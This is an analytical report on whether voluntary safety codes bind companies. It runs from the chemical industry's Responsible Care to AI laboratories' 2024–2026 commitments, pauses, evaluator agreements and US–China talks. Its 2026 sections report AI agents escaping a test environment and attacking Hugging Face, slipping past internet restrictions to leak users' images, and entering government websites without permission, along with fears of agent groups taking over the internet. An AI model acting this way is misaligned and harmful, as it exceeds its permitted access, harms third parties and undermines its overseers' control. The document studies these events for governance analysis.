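In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The next year, Canadian producers started a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members may have wanted to prevent another disaster, restore public trust or discourage new regulation, and the code didn't require them to say which.

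The American association made the code a condition of membership, but for years it let companies assess themselves and had no explicit penalties for falling short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the results with data from 1987 to 1996. They used a public inventory in which American plants have to report their toxic emissions, so they didn't rely on what members said about themselves. Members improved no faster than other chemical companies, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

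King and Lenox also found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join Responsible Care. They could share in its reputation without first cleaning up, whereas the IMF generally admitted countries to Article VIII status only after they had removed their restrictions. If AI laboratories could join a safety code without first improving their practices, joining might even be evidence of a poor safety record.

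Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied plants from 1988 to 2001, using a method designed to account for companies' reasons for joining. They estimated that participation raised toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. In another study, however, they found that it reduced accidents. One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and attracts attention, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. A company that cared mainly about its profits and reputation would therefore have more reason to prevent accidents.

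Sanctions seem to affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared codes run by four trade associations and found that the forest and paper industry's code, which expelled companies that didn't comply, attracted cleaner firms than Responsible Care did.

In the 2000s, the American chemical association began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The auditors check that a company has procedures for managing its risks, which is easier to establish than whether those procedures reduce pollution. Around the same time, the association also made members report more about their performance, so the audits' effect is hard to isolate. There is much less evidence on the audited program than on the earlier one, and what there is doesn't settle whether audits without strong penalties are enough.

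Of these cases, Responsible Care is the closest to a voluntary code among AI laboratories. Its members were competitors that shared a reputation, feared regulation and could each benefit from the others' good behaviour. They were not racing for a decisive lead, so they probably had less reason to cheat than AI laboratories would. Researchers could also check their emissions in a public inventory, whereas much of an AI laboratory's safety work is visible only inside the company.

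## How AI laboratories and governments have kept their safety commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

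The promise to give up a model was demanding, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, much as members of Responsible Care assessed themselves in that program's early years. A developer seeking a lead over its rivals could sign and then choose thresholds it never expected to reach.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not specify the capabilities at which they would stop development, so nobody could tell when their most demanding promise applied. The low scores don't prove that companies broke their word, because the criteria go beyond what they promised in Seoul. Signatories that published no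 framework more clearly failed to keep their commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on safety promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%. But the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reason not to describe its security.

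Companies were also late with promised documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six. These lapses were small, but they happened before the commitments had required anyone to give up a model.

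### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It removed this promise in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had similarly written in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

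Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Critics replied that the company had abandoned the promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive.

In the running example, the old promise meant holding back even when a rival races, for a payoff of 0 instead of 2. An assurance type would want to withdraw such a promise once its confidence in its rivals fell below 2/3, and a lead-seeking type would want to withdraw it at any time, so Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of its motive.

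The old promise also gave rivals no reason to hold back, since a lead-seeker could race against Anthropic and collect 5 in every round. A promise to hold back as long as others did would have given them a reason. But Anthropic judges for itself how large its lead is, so a rival can't tell what it would have to do to keep Anthropic holding back.

A few months later, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The post argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will never slow down.

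### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI suspended training of one of the models involved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress might have to slow, but warned that the largest developers might use regulation to shut out competitors and that an agreement among them could look like collusion. An appeal signed by 1,178 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow development if necessary.

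OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked to the escape. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. OpenAI used the time to harden its research environments and expand its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

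In September, an OpenAI agent training on search tasks found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The incident leaked users' images. Other agents had accessed government websites without permission. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests.

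The two-week pause ended before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September pause also seems to have ended, since OpenAI wrote about it in the past tense on 30 November and had released another model, GPT-6.2, by then. But OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 before the pause, so its release does not show when training resumed.

OpenAI said that the September pause hurt its competitive position. *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a digest of press reports by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company's annualised revenue stayed flat at $50 billion from September to November, almost a fifth below its target. But it attributes the shortfall to a weak debut for GPT-6.2, slower growth in customers' spending and competition from Anthropic. The figures are also uncertain, since Axios had put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion in September,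 and they don't show how much the pause cost OpenAI.

Each of these pauses followed an accident, so they are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of AI agents could pursue targets nobody had given them. Amodei feared that a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

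Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the running example, he said that his beliefs about risk had changed but his motives had not. Rivals could examine some of his evidence, because the testing organisation METR had investigated the attack.

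He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would require government help because of competition law.
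3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei also promised that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he supported restricting sales of advanced chips to China. He was therefore offering to show restraint toward his American competitors while asking his government to keep China behind.

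The responses came within days. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects most of them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds a qualification from Musk, and ETV Bharat reports Mark Zuckerberg's position.

| Who | Response | New commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and thought companies could begin without an antitrust exemption | Evaluators with employee-like access |
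| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right", but research itself was unlikely to slow | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body | None |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backed outside auditors, but wanted room for open models and more voices in the decisions | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security | None |

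Musk and Amodei proposed different kinds of slowdown, though they seemed to agree. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, while Musk suggested that they could continue their research but withhold new capabilities from the public. A laboratory that withheld its best models could still use them to build better ones, and its rivals would see less of what it had. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between developing an AI system and deploying it makes cheating more attractive, so Musk's version could weaken an agreement to slow development.

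*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) objects that Musk's endorsement didn't require him to give up anything. Altman's endorsement was more informative because he promised something outsiders could later check.

### Admitting the evaluators

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's public models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes. But testing a finished model reveals little about how a company trained it or which models the company uses internally.

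Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was to pay for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

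METR, a nonprofit, was a more independent choice. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that only METR had the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level needed the company's permission to publish.

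In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said his former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders, which matters because evaluators depend partly on what staff tell them.

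On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms differ from those METR obtained at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Broad, much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, data, records and researchers |
| Conversations with staff | Open, except on customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
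| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Protest against redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of organisations but concluded that the terms of its agreements with them fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had not mentioned the promise and had presented the agreements as fulfilling a later White House accord. Apollo's team of six would spend four months examining whether models might work secretly against the company and whether anyone would notice.

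Neither company showed evaluators everything an employee might see. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even a well-meaning laboratory has intellectual property to protect, and Coe and Vaynman describe a similar conflict between inspection and secrecy in arms control. So Anthropic's refusal to share its model architecture is poor evidence that it is hiding something else.

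In November, under the arrangement at Anthropic, METR publicly reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast because of help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The finding supported Amodei's case for slowing down, but competitors also learned from it how quickly Anthropic was advancing. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, such news can make a close race more dangerous.

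### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the safety work was not ready. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

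The company would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research was exempt. Amodei wanted the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait between models absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain. These totals overstate the benefit if researchers can do other useful work while they wait.

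Six weeks was a larger sacrifice relative to the gaps between competing laboratories. Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He also wrote in October that Anthropic had given up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

Outsiders have no easy way to check these sacrifices. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides when its safety work is finished. In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the filing would have carried legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place. But Anthropic kept releasing commercial products, including Opus 5.5 in September and two more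 models on 9 November.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November without waiting for Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google had signed no agreement to slow down, so it broke no promise. But Hassabis had publicly supported pacing, and a rival that relied on his words to predict what Google would do would have been wrong.

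OpenAI responded to Amodei within hours. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies would raise the limit as they became more confident in their safeguards. Altman and Brockman wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. The Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) notes that they did not explain who would enforce the limit.

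They suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of what models gain by reasoning step by step. If each laboratory measured the limit differently, they would be as unsure of the threshold as the groups that failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

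### Suspicions about the companies' motives

Amodei's critics suggested commercial motives for his conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that the concern might be genuine but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He argued that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez of Cohere compared the plan to a cartel. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already accused AI laboratories of stressing security problems to sell security products.

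Some of these suspicions predate the September proposal. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. In July, Altman acknowledged that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to concentrate control over AI in a few companies. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said that freely available Chinese models could undermine the leading laboratories' business, which gives those laboratories a commercial reason to support restrictions.

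The table compares four possible motives with what the companies had done by early December.

| Possible motive | Conduct it would lead us to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A better share price | Visible but cheap restraint, mostly before the company sells shares | Anthropic disclosed a delay before its listing on 19 November and announced further measures afterwards, while its products kept appearing |
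| Protection from new competitors | Support for rules that newcomers can't afford, and for a national law that overrides stricter state laws | Amodei proposed rules for frontier companies, but opposed broadly overriding state laws or weakening companies' liability |
| A strategic retreat | A pause when a company is behind or its model has failed | GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own tests, whereas Anthropic was near the front when it delayed training |
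| Fear of disaster | Costly restraint that continues after the public loses interest | Too early to tell |

Anthropic announced more restraint eleven days after its listing. This timing counts slightly against the share-price explanation, since a company that cared only about the sale would have had less reason to make the announcement afterwards. But Anthropic still had a share price to protect, and its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warns against attributing the rise to the essay, because a major stock index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy.

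Amodei's position on state laws and liability is stronger evidence against the charge that he wants to protect Anthropic from competitors. A company seeking such protection would normally welcome a single national rule and a defence against lawsuits. Even so, rules written for today's leading laboratories could burden a newcomer that caught up with them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, fears that the leading laboratories would write those rules and shut out newcomers.

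A strategic retreat is harder to rule out for OpenAI. If GPT-6.1 Astra was unreliable, the company may have had little to gain from releasing it, and presenting the decision to withhold it as a safety measure would have been good publicity. Internal tests could show whether the model was otherwise good enough to sell. Dated training plans could show whether Anthropic was ready to begin in November or would have missed the date anyway for lack of chips or data.

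Anthropic's actions over the next few months could also distinguish fear of disaster from the other motives. It has promised to extend its delay if the safety work isn't ready in January, when investors will want new products and Google may have gained ground. Ending the delay on schedule would reveal little about the company's motives, but a further delay that METR confirmed, or a decision to give competitors the safety methods developed in the meantime, would be harder to explain as marketing.

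If OpenAI paused without first having an accident, that could also be evidence of its motives. The best-documented facts so far are that OpenAI stopped after incidents, that Anthropic postponed some work without reporting one, and that both companies gave evaluators access on limited terms. Their reasons are still only inferred, and a company can have several at once. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic and xAI were both raising money for expansion while their leaders endorsed a slower pace.

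### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown within two days. He argued that it would help China, called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reason as "whoever wins AI wins". In the running example's terms, Trump publicly described his government as a lead-seeking type.

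His refusal also left Amodei's second step without the government support it needed. Without it, the companies could still admit evaluators, but a joint limit on progress would have exposed them to competition law.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal safety controls, oversight by a committee of each company's board, and an outside auditor or evaluator, but includes no commitment to slow AI development. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

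The signatories could want different things and still accept these terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators. Meta could sign without conceding that a slowdown was necessary. Trump could praise the companies for policing themselves while avoiding regulation that might slow an industry on which the economy and the stock market increasingly depended. This made the accord easy to sign, but it also made each signature poor evidence that the signatory would accept a more burdensome limit.

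The accord may still have helped to preserve the evaluator pledges. OpenAI cited it when signing its November agreements, even though the accord was weaker than what Altman had promised in September. A company that wants to retreat from a strong promise can cite a weaker one to justify doing so. But without the accord, OpenAI might have had less reason to sign anything.

The government was more willing to ask for restraint when a particular kind of research worried it. Ghosts in the Machine, citing the New York Times, says that by early December the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. The agency could have made this request just to protect secret communications, so it doesn't suggest that Trump had changed his mind about the wider race.

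### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Four days before the accord, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, concluded a summit in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Their published accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ on the name of the talks and the timing of the next exchange. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with the next exchange by November, while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange in November.

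Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and claimed that Xi seemed to like his alternative. China's foreign ministry replied that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, but neither confirmed nor denied his claim, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

The difference in wording is harmless while the governments only talk, but it could matter once they have to decide what to report. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly than Trump does, so an official could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI agent fell outside a channel for superintelligence incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would need to agree on a threshold for warning each other. They would also need laws or rules requiring their companies to report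 incidents to them.

A warning channel requires much less of the two governments than a slowdown would. Suppose that an American AI agent escapes and attacks a Chinese hospital. Both governments gain if Washington can quickly explain that the attack was an accident, so the channel can survive even if each is determined to win the race, unlike an unenforced agreement to hold back in a single round. But a warning can expose what a country's laboratories are building, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

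Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model shows why a country in that position may refuse a mutual pause even if it fears catastrophe. Amodei's proposal gave China another reason for suspicion because it combined a slowdown with continued limits on China's access to chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance.

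The agreement was also part of a larger bargain struck at the same summit, which included a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an extension of the two countries' trade truce. Either government might therefore have accepted the AI dialogue mainly to help the trade talks, and might lose interest if those talks failed.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still setting up the warning channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an account of his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, mentions no meeting between the two delegations. Bessent's remarks confirm that the American government still supported the dialogue six weeks after the summit, but not that the promised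 November exchange took place.
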